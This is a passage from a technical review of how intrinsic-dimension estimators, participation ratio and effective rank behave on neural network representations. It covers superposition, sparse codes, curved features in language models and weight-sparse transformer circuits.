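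Gride reaches the right answer with far less random error. But its estimates fall from 3 to 1 without levelling off at the scales in the table, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to stop at the last row. That row also uses neighbourhoods that contain nearly a third of the data, which is hard to call local. The confidence intervals cover only the random variation in the model, and six of the eight exclude the true value of 1 by a wide margin.

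Researchers are still working on how to choose the scale. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to adapt it to the data. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between maximum-likelihood estimates with k from 5 to 1,000, and close agreement with TwoNN. Such agreement makes it less likely that small-scale noise produced the result, but it doesn't rule out errors that affect every scale and every estimator in the family.

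### Errors from noise, sampling and high dimension

Noise can make the estimates much too high. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, compared networks with built-in rotational symmetry to ordinary ones, and also planned to compare the intrinsic dimensions of their representations. He first tested the estimators on artificial spheres with known dimensions from 1 to 8, using 500 points in a 32-dimensional space with noise of 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, with a worst case of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the 50 percent limit Adly had set in advance, so he drew no conclusions from the intrinsic dimensions of his networks.

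A rough calculation shows why so little noise distorts the estimate so much. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are about 0.013 apart on average. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves every point by about 0.28, more than 20 times that spacing. A point's nearest neighbour then depends mostly on which other point happened to receive similar noise, so TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise. On a sphere of higher dimension, 500 points lie much farther apart, so the same noise matters less.

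The large ambient dimension, which Adly partly blames, seems to matter only because the noise fills it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) placed noiseless data with a true dimension of 50 in spaces of different sizes, and the estimates barely changed. Conversely, noise does limited harm if it has few extra dimensions to fill. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), TwoNN estimates for a ten-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space rose from 9.40 to 10.51 as the noise increased. The estimate at an intermediate noise level, 9.82, was nearly right only because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

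A trained network may not have this kind of random noise, but weak, repeatable variation affects neighbour distances in the same way. If a layer represents one strong variable and many weak ones, TwoNN counts mostly the strong one when the inputs are sampled sparsely, and more of the weak ones when they are sampled densely.

The estimates also depend on how the inputs were chosen. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) spaced up to 200 points evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1, and the TwoNN estimate diverged toward infinity as points were added. Every interior point has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so μ is 1 and ln μ is 0. Only the two end points contribute, each with a ratio of about 2, so the estimate is roughly N/(2 ln 2), or about 144 for 200 points. Maximum likelihood also missed the true value, though a larger k reduces the error. With k = 20, its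 formula gives about 1.2 for an interior point on an evenly spaced line.

Both estimators assume that the points are independent random draws, but points on a regular grid are not. Researchers can easily create a grid by accident when they study small networks, because they often test them on every possible input to an artificial task or on evenly spaced values of one variable. Drawing the values at random avoids the problem for the clock hand. Dependence between points is harder to avoid when the inputs are several crops of one photograph or consecutive positions in one text.

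Mordacq and colleagues instead estimate dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For n points in d dimensions, the tree's total length grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). Along a curve, the length levels off once there are enough points, while on a surface it grows as the square root of n. If m is the slope of log length against log n, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m). This works on the helix, but in high dimensions it needs a very precise slope, since dimensions of 50 and 100 correspond to slopes of 0.98 and 0.99.

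All the estimators in this family become less accurate in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, 20 times for each dimension. TwoNN and maximum likelihood both fell further below the true value as the dimension grew, and changing k didn't fix it. This happens because a neighbourhood that contains only a few points is no longer small. In a two-dimensional disc with 5,000 points, a circle around the centre that contains two of them on average has 2 percent of the disc's radius. In a 50-dimensional ball, the same calculation gives 86 percent. Most points also lie close to the edge of such a ball, where much of their neighbourhood is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formula expects.

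Researchers often respond by calling the estimate a lower bound, which can be enough for a one-sided claim. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept with natural images of that concept. The natural images have a dimension low enough to estimate reliably from the available samples, and even the lower bound for the network's set is far higher. The same reasoning could support a claim that an ordinary network has a higher dimension than a constrained one, provided the constrained network's estimate is low enough to trust. But estimates can also be too high, as with Adly's 18.7 for a circle, which has dimension 1. Treating an estimate as a lower bound is safe only if noise and uneven sampling haven't pushed it up.

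### Rising estimates and the Lipschitz argument

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the bias varies, even between the layers of one network. A steady bias would matter little for comparisons, since two estimates that were both half the true value would still be in the right order, but a varying bias can change that order.

They start from many earlier studies of image and language models, which found that the estimated ID rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Some researchers have read this as a sign that the network is forming abstractions. But almost every layer in common use is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor L. Such a function can't raise the intrinsic dimension.

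The proof defines the dimension at a point by how fast the share of the data within a distance r of it falls as r shrinks. In d dimensions, the share falls as r^d. A Lipschitz layer sends points within r of an input x to points within Lr of the output f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around the output holds at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius r around the input. The constant L doesn't affect the exponent as r goes to zero, so the share around the output can't fall faster than r^d. The layer can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a curve, but can't raise it.

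So the true ID can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Since the estimates rise in the early layers, they can't differ from the true ID by just a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer checked whether mixing image classes caused the rise by analysing the seven largest ImageNet categories separately in four image networks, but the estimates still rose. The estimates also rose in the early layers of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia when measured with Gride on the last position of 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

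Some operations are not Lipschitz everywhere. Standard attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Keeping the k largest activations and zeroing the rest, a common way to enforce sparsity, can make the output jump when two activations swap rank. This discontinuity is probably harmless here, because the operation divides the space into finitely many regions and is Lipschitz within each, and the dimension of a finite union is the largest dimension among its parts.

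Schulte and Rügamer prove the stronger result that every layer of every language model has a true ID of zero, whatever the estimators return. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts, however long, can be put in a numbered list. Each prompt gives one activation vector per position in a given layer, so the possible vectors can be listed too, and a set of points that can be listed has dimension zero. They don't extend this to images, because brightness and colour vary continuously in the world even though a file stores them in steps.

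#### What drives the estimates

All of these estimators depend on ratios of neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios toward 1 and raises the estimates. For example, if every point has neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate is 1/ln(1.1), or about 10. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20. Doubling both distances instead would leave it at about 10, because the ratio would stay the same.

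They observe that the language models' activation vectors get longer from layer to layer and suggest that this expansion drives the neighbour distances. But stretching everything equally would leave the ratios unchanged, so growth in length can't be sufficient. The distances to close neighbours must also grow by a larger proportion than the distances to far ones. In the image networks with convolutional layers, the vectors mostly get shorter.

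A layer can raise the estimate by adding variation in new directions. Suppose it moves every pair of inputs apart by a further √3, at right angles to their existing differences. Distances of 1.0 and 1.1 become 2.00 and 2.05, and the estimate rises from about 10 to about 39. This can happen without breaking the Lipschitz bound. A curve that winds through many directions is one-dimensional, but points sampled farther apart than its windings look like a higher-dimensional cloud.

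Schulte and Rügamer's last comparison fits this account. They calculated the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank defined in the previous section. Across layers, it rose and fell much as the estimated ID did, in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The number of units didn't explain the pattern, since it is 4,096 in every layer of the language models, and neither did the average angle between activation vectors, which hardly changed. They conclude that ID estimates may mostly reflect how variance spreads over linear directions. However, they only showed that the curves look similar, and didn't test what happens when one quantity changes while the other is held fixed. The Swiss roll shows that the two can differ when the points are dense enough.

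### How far the argument reaches

The theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, and a finite sample gives no information about them. It rules out the claim that a layer raised the true ID, but the data may still spread out in more directions than before at the scale of the neighbour distances, which could be a real and useful fact about the layer.

There is also a case for preferring the finite-scale number. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule whose atoms all jiggle slightly. Strictly, its configurations have three dimensions for every atom, which is what a perfect estimator with unlimited data would return. They call that number irrelevant in practice because the molecule moves significantly in only a few directions. The result about language models also supports using a finite-scale number, because a quantity that is zero for every layer of every model can't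 distinguish a readable network from an unreadable one.

An ID estimate can be informative even if it doesn't equal the true ID. Mordacq and colleagues applied their spanning-tree estimate to 33 pretrained image models and compared it with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's representation. Models with lower estimates tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This result complicates the link between ID and entropy, because RankMe, an earlier method for judging such models, treats a high effective rank as a sign of quality. If both methods work, estimated ID and effective rank can move in opposite directions between networks, even though they rise and fall together across the layers of one network.

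The theorem is also of little use for comparing networks, because it only bounds the ID of each network's representations by that of its own inputs. If a constrained and an ordinary network receive the same images, the true ID of both representations is at most that of the images, but either could be lower than the other. Schulte and Rügamer could show that the estimates put layers in the wrong order because the theorem determines the right order in advance. No such order is known for two separately trained networks, so their argument can't show that an estimated difference between the networks is wrong.

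The bias in these estimates evidently changes between layers that share the same inputs, training and often width, so we can't assume it cancels when we compare two networks. Networks trained under different rules differ in more ways than these layers do, and an interpretability constraint may alter the strength of weak activations or the spread of variance, both of which change the estimates.

### Comparing a constrained network with an ordinary one

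Suppose TwoNN gives 12 for a constrained network and 25 for an ordinary one, on the same 1,000 independently drawn inputs. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the random uncertainty in each value is about 6 percent. The average log ratio of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance is 0.083 in the constrained network and 0.040 in the other, so second neighbours are relatively farther away than first neighbours in the constrained network. This difference doesn't establish that the constrained network uses 13 fewer variables.

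Both networks may instead represent the same variables, with the ordinary network giving more variance to the weaker ones. Repeating the estimate with Gride at several neighbour orders would help to check this. Neighbour order is a better common scale than distance because activations may be larger in one network than in the other, while the 64 nearest neighbours make up the same share of the inputs in both. If the gap in estimated dimension closes at higher neighbour orders, it came from fine variation, which might be noise or something the network uses. A gap that stays about the same is better evidence of a difference in overall structure, although bias in high dimensions could still distort its size.

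Adly's calibration is worth copying here. It uses artificial data with a known dimension and the same number of points, width and approximate noise level as the real activations. If the estimator can't distinguish a dimension of 12 from one of 25 on those data, it can't do so on the networks either. Calibrating each network separately is safer, since the constraint may have changed the noise level. Reporting the effective rank next to the estimated ID would show whether the ID adds any information to the rank.

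Even a perfect estimate of ID, like the PR, can't show whether features line up with units, because rotating a representation preserves every distance. If a network never merges inputs that differ, and never shrinks small differences without limit, its representation also has exactly the same true ID as its inputs. Schulte and Rügamer include this result but give it little weight, because most networks aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions. It matters more here because it implies that a constraint can lower the true ID only by making the network discard some of the variation in its inputs. Reorganising the same information into readable units would leave the true ID unchanged.

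The estimators are most trustworthy on artificial tasks with a few continuous variables, where researchers can draw as many random inputs as they need. For example, researchers could train a constrained and an ordinary network to read the clock hand, then estimate the ID of each. Both estimates should be 1, because each network has to map different angles to different points, even if one uses a plain circle and the other a ring that winds through 50 dimensions.

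## How superposition, sparse codes and curved features change each measure

We assume noise-free activations, unlimited inputs and a layer whose features we know in advance. Even under these conditions, none of these measures counts features, so we show what each one returns instead.

### Superposition

Suppose a layer of d units represents n features as directions, as in the working model from the first section. Each direction has length 1, and each feature's strength varies independently of the others, with variance 1. The PR needs two numbers from the covariance matrix:

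- The sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance, n.
- The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared overlaps (inner products) over all n² pairs of features. Each feature overlaps with itself by exactly 1, which contributes n. For random directions, the squared overlap of two different features averages 1/d, so the other n(n − 1) pairs contribute n(n − 1)/d.

The PR is therefore approximately

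n² / (n + n(n − 1)/d) ≈ nd/(n + d).

Equivalently, 1/PR ≈ 1/n + 1/d. The finite-sample formula of Chun and colleagues reduces to this when the number of inputs is unlimited, the true dimension is n, and each of the d units mixes the features at random.

When a layer represents 400 features in 100 units, its PR is 80. A monosemantic layer of the same width has room for only 100 features, one per unit, and its PR is 100. A constraint that made the original layer monosemantic at the same width would therefore raise its PR by 25%, even though the layer would lose 300 features. A monosemantic layer wide enough for all 400 features has a PR of 400, five times the original value, although it represents the same features.

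The PR also changes little with n once features greatly outnumber units. Doubling the features from 400 to 800 raises it only from 80 to 89, and it cannot exceed 100. Solving the formula for n gives 400 features for a PR of 80 and 900 for a PR of 90, so a small error in the PR causes a large error in the estimated feature count.

The other variance-based measures have the same problem. Random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the superposed layer lie between about 1 and 9, with an average of 4. The layer's strict rank is 100, its effective rank is about 88 and its stable rank is about 44. All three measures equal 100 for the narrow monosemantic layer and 400 for the wide one.

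These results assume that all features have equal variance, which is unrealistic for language. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that word frequencies follow a power law. The variance of a rare feature is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. If the variance of each of the 400 features is inversely proportional to its rank, the superposed layer has a PR of about 21. A monosemantic layer that keeps only the 100 most common features has a PR of about 16, and one wide enough for all 400 has a PR of about 26. Losing 300 features now lowers the PR instead of raising it. A rise or fall in PR therefore doesn't show whether the layer gained or lost features unless we know the features' variances.

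Ordinary training settings can also change the number of features a network stores at a fixed width. In a close variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay, a term that usually shrinks the weights at each training step. With strong decay, the model stored roughly one feature per dimension. With negative decay, which pushed the feature vectors toward length 1, it stored nearly all the features as overlapping vectors. Models with more superposition had lower loss at the same width. Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of open language models. This is another reason to compare constrained and ordinary networks at equal loss instead of equal width.

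### The Welch bound

Training can find better arrangements than random directions. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) derives the smallest possible overlap from the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is also the denominator of the PR. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal, and it is then n²/d. Subtracting the n self-overlaps and dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives

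average squared overlap ≥ (n²/d − n)/(n(n − 1)) = (n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, which gave the minimum overlap of 1/4 for the three colours in a plane. For 400 features in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.0075, compared with 0.01 for random directions. Features reach the bound when their directions cover all d dimensions equally, an arrangement called a tight frame. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so the PR is 100, as in the narrow monosemantic layer. As a network packs its features better, it therefore becomes harder to distinguish by its PR from a network without superposition.

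Small networks do learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the model tended to represent features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with one pair per dimension. Thirty dimensions then hold 60 features, but the PR is 30, the same as for 30 features that each have their own unit.

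The bound also means that at least one pair must overlap by at least the square root of the same expression, or about 0.087 in the example. The largest overlap can be this small only if every pair overlaps by the same amount. Liu and colleagues note that this is possible in d real dimensions only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2, or 5,050 features for 100 dimensions.

A network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a version of the bound that covers this case. Separate reading directions can't reduce the average interference below what a single tight frame achieves, because using that frame for both storing and reading already reaches the minimum.

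If the feature directions are known, other measures describe the packing better than the PR. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) rescales the average squared overlap so that 0 is the Welch bound, 1 is random packing, and anything above 1 is worse than random. This number also stays the same when the representation is rotated, so it doesn't show whether features line up with units. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives each feature a fraction of a dimension, which shrinks as other features overlap with it, and proves that the fractions add up to at most the rank. In the random example, each of the 400 features gets about a fifth of a dimension, for a total of about 80.

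Counting features requires a different formula. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a participation ratio calculated from the lengths of the feature vectors instead of the covariance eigenvalues. If k feature vectors have equal length and the others have length zero, the ratio is k, even when k exceeds the width of the layer. The ratio correctly gives 100 for the narrow monosemantic layer and 400 for the other two. It is easy to calculate only in a toy model, where the feature vectors are rows of the weight matrix, because in a real network researchers first have to find the features.

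### Sparse codes

The PR depends only on variances and overlaps, so it is the same whether a feature is active on every input or on one in a thousand. Intrinsic dimension, however, depends on how many features are active at once.

Suppose a monosemantic layer has 100 features, and each input activates three of them, chosen at random, with varying strengths. Around a typical input, only those three strengths can change without another feature switching on, so the local dimension is 3. The whole representation consists of 161,700 flat three-dimensional pieces, one for each possible set of active features (100 × 99 × 98/6). *Non-Parametric Inference Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) describes sparse data in this way to show that they have a low intrinsic dimension.

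The PR of this layer is close to 100 (about 99 if the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1), because all the units have the same variance and are almost uncorrelated. The correlation is slightly negative because only three features are active at once, so when one is active, each of the others is less likely to be. If each input activated 30 features instead of three, the PR would still be about 99, but the local dimension would rise from three to 30. A constraint on the number of active features can therefore cut the true intrinsic dimension to a tenth and leave the PR almost unchanged.

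Neighbour-based estimators are meant to detect this difference, but they need several inputs on the same flat piece. Among 10,000 inputs, each shares its active set with an average of only 9,999/161,700 ≈ 0.06 others. TwoNN needs at least two, and only about 0.2 percent of the inputs have that many. Each input has about 18 others that share two of its three active features. An input's nearest neighbours therefore usually lie on other pieces, so their distances depend on the gaps between pieces.

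The size of the error depends on the feature strengths. If active features always have nearly the same strength, all the inputs that share two features with a given input are at nearly the same distance from it. The ratio of the two nearest distances is then close to 1, and TwoNN gives an estimate far above 3. For each input to have, on average, two others on its own piece, the sample would need more than 320,000 inputs. With three active features out of 400, there are 10.6 million pieces, and the sample would need about 21 million inputs. Finite samples rarely have the even local density that these estimators assume, according to *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, and sparse codes are an extreme case.

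The local dimension of 3 is still a real property of the code. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) estimated probability densities from data with three nonzero coordinates in spaces of 5, 10 and 50 dimensions. The error shrank at the same rate in all three spaces as the sample grew to 10,000 points. A method designed for sparse data can use that structure even where TwoNN can't recover the local dimension.

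Sparsity also lets a much smaller layer hold the same code. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) shows that keeping every code distinct takes as many dimensions as any two of the flat pieces can span together. Two sets of three features span at most six dimensions, so with suitable directions a six-unit layer could in principle hold all 100 features. This only ensures that no two codes land on the same point, and recovering a code from six numbers could be extremely sensitive to small errors. The six-unit layer's PR would be at most 6, compared with 99 when each feature has its own unit, so the PR can vary widely for the same features and the same sparsity.

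### Curved features

Suppose the clock-hand layer from the first section has units for the cosine and sine of the angle, of twice the angle, and so on up to ten times the angle. If all angles are equally likely, each of the 20 coordinates has variance 1/2. No two are correlated, because the product of any two averages to zero over a full turn. The covariance matrix therefore has 20 equal eigenvalues, and the PR is 20. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, because the activation vector traces a closed curve as the hand goes round.

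A thousand random angles are enough for TwoNN to estimate a dimension of about 1, because neighbouring angles are then so close that even the fastest wave, with ten cycles per turn, changes little between them.

The PR of a curve depends on how sharply it bends. If the variance of each harmonic falls as the inverse square of its frequency, the same ten harmonics give a PR of about 4.4 instead of 20. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* studies a more natural case, in which every unit has a preferred value of a circular variable and responds less as the variable moves away from it. It finds that the number of components needed for a fixed share of the variance is inversely proportional to the width of that response, so halving the width doubles the number. A unit that responds only to angles near 90 degrees may be easier to name than one that responds to half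 the circle, so an interpretability constraint might narrow the responses. That would raise the PR without adding a variable.

### Curved features in language models

The case for curved features in language models got much stronger in 2024. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be broken down into one-dimensional ones. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can turn it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds are mutually exclusive. The two coordinates of a point on a circle meet neither condition, because each limits the other and both are usually nonzero.

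When similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders were grouped, the GPT-2-small groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They then overwrote the circular part of the activation with the point for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues also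 said they didn't know why they hadn't found more interpretable features of this kind.

Later work found curves that bend through more dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged a layer's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve with intrinsic dimension 1, and six principal components hold 95 percent of their variance. Removing these components had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

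Linear regression on the activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the activations representing the counts lie on a curve. High accuracy from a linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature lies along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary. Placing them all on one line would either crowd neighbouring counts together or make the activation vectors for high counts very long. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. In their simulation of this trade-off, extra dimensions made the curve bend more. If trained networks do the same, a wider network could have a higher PR than a narrower one for the same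 variable.

Several other studies report similar shapes:

- *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a helix-like curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing three components that contain it greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.
- *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recounts a result by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized models place whole numbers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period can take up two linear dimensions, so a single number can occupy about eight.
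- *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) tested whether seven open models represent where objects are in the night sky. In six of them, a linear readout recovered positions with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A sphere has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and, if evenly covered, a PR of 3.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found colours arranged on a curved surface by hue and lightness. Moving activations along such shapes changed the model's output smoothly.

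The shapes may come from the training text rather than from anything specific to one network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) analyzes how often words occur together. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are sine and cosine waves, which place the months on a circle. Simple word-embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence, show the same circles. A constrained and an ordinary network trained on the same text would therefore probably both start with a tendency to form them.

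#### Rings or separate points

The averages for the twelve months can form a circle even if the model doesn't use the space between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a rival explanation proposed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features also produces a circle. Under this explanation, the months would be twelve ordinary features in superposition.

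*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the weekday circle directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each weekday and large between weekdays, so the response came in steps. Moving the activation in a late layer gave a smoother response, as an earlier study had found. But a late layer is so close to the output that this result may tell us little about how the model represents days.

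Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that place the activation between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation toward the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved inward from one of them rather than to a point between them.

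In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

Weekdays are an unusually favourable case for this result because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states a model uses. The character-count curve is probably closer to continuous, because its 150 values overlap so much that linear classifiers miss the count by about five characters.

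Seven evenly spaced points on a circle and a complete ring both have a PR of 2, but the points have an intrinsic dimension of 0 and the ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1. In real activations, each point is a cluster, so TwoNN would mostly measure the scatter within each cluster, which the surrounding words cause.

### The measures side by side

All values in the table are for noise-free data. In the first four rows, every feature varies on every input.

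| Case | Features or variables | Strict rank | Effective rank | PR | True ID | Estimate from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, one unit each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Usually too low |
| 400 features in 100 units, random directions | 400 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 100 | Usually too low |
| 400 features in 100 units, at the Welch bound | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Usually too low |
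| 400 features, one unit each | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | Usually too low |
| 100 features, one unit each, three active per input | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 3 | Unreliable with 10,000 inputs |
| Closed curve with ten equal harmonics | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | About 1 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a circle | 1, with seven values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Undefined, because repeated points have distance zero |

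## Networks trained to have sparse weights or activations

Most of the evidence that sparse weights make language models easier to interpret comes from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, introduced in the first section. Their main result concerns how many connections a model needs for one task, whereas the PR and related measures count dimensions.

### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues begin training with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, then tighten the limit over the first half of training. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, and a weight set to zero after one training step can return if a later update makes it large enough. Because the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, they can widen a model without increasing that number.

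Even a sparse model is too large to read in full, so the researchers looked for the part that performs a single task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. A switched-off node always outputs its average activation over the training data.

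An optimiser then adjusts the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The nodes left on at a task loss of 0.15 form the circuit. The circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

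Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact sharply reduced performance on the task.

### Cost and scale

When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduces both circuit size and pretraining loss.

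The main obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

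They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They tested this on only two tasks in four-layer models, and the effect was weaker on the second task.

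### Small circuits can have many dimensions

A sparse weight matrix can preserve as many directions as a dense one. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has one nonzero weight in a thousand, about the same share as Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and it preserves all 1,000 directions. A matrix of the same size filled with ones is fully dense, but every output entry is the sum of the inputs, so the outputs vary along only one direction.

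Circuits also describe single tasks, while the PR describes a layer's activations over all inputs, so a layer with smaller circuits can have a higher PR. Suppose a sparse layer of 1,000 units supports 100 tasks, each with its own ten units. If the units vary independently and with equal variance, the PR is 1,000. A dense layer that supports the same tasks with 100 units, all of them needed for every task, has circuits ten times as large, but its PR can't exceed 100.

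Pruning also removes some of the variation, because it holds the nodes outside a circuit constant. In the full model, those nodes still vary and contribute to its PR. The two main neurons and two main attention channels in the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other inputs.

Gao and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as weights became sparser, which means that more of its channels were close to zero on most inputs and far from zero on a few. Kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, so it can rise without any change in the PR. As the previous section explained, a sparse code that gives each feature its own unit can have a high PR.

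They also tested how well the circuits worked when each node could take only two values. Restricting the nodes this way was generally harder with sparser weights when the total number of weights stayed fixed, although the results were noisy. This may be because the sparse models use fewer connections but carry more information in the strength of each activation.

No published study appears to compare the PR or intrinsic dimension of weight-sparse and dense transformers at equal loss, so we don't know whether weight sparsity raises or lowers either one in these models. Gao and colleagues have released the weights of their sparse models, so other researchers could measure both quantities.

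### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task in the same way as the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on other inputs rather than their average.

An independent replication, using models trained on simple English stories, supported the claim about circuit size but cast doubt on faithfulness. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, which is a useful check because a sparse network has fewer edges between almost any set of nodes.

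The replication's author then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the full model in training, so the pruning method had apparently built a circuit for it from existing nodes.

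Another test used sentences about two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was also right on 81 percent of sentences about two people of the same gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the correct answer almost no probability on those sentences, so these circuits can't have used the full model's method.

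Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, and the normalisation step before the output scales them back up, which exaggerates the effect of the few nodes that remain. Holding the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger but improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in only one of two models.

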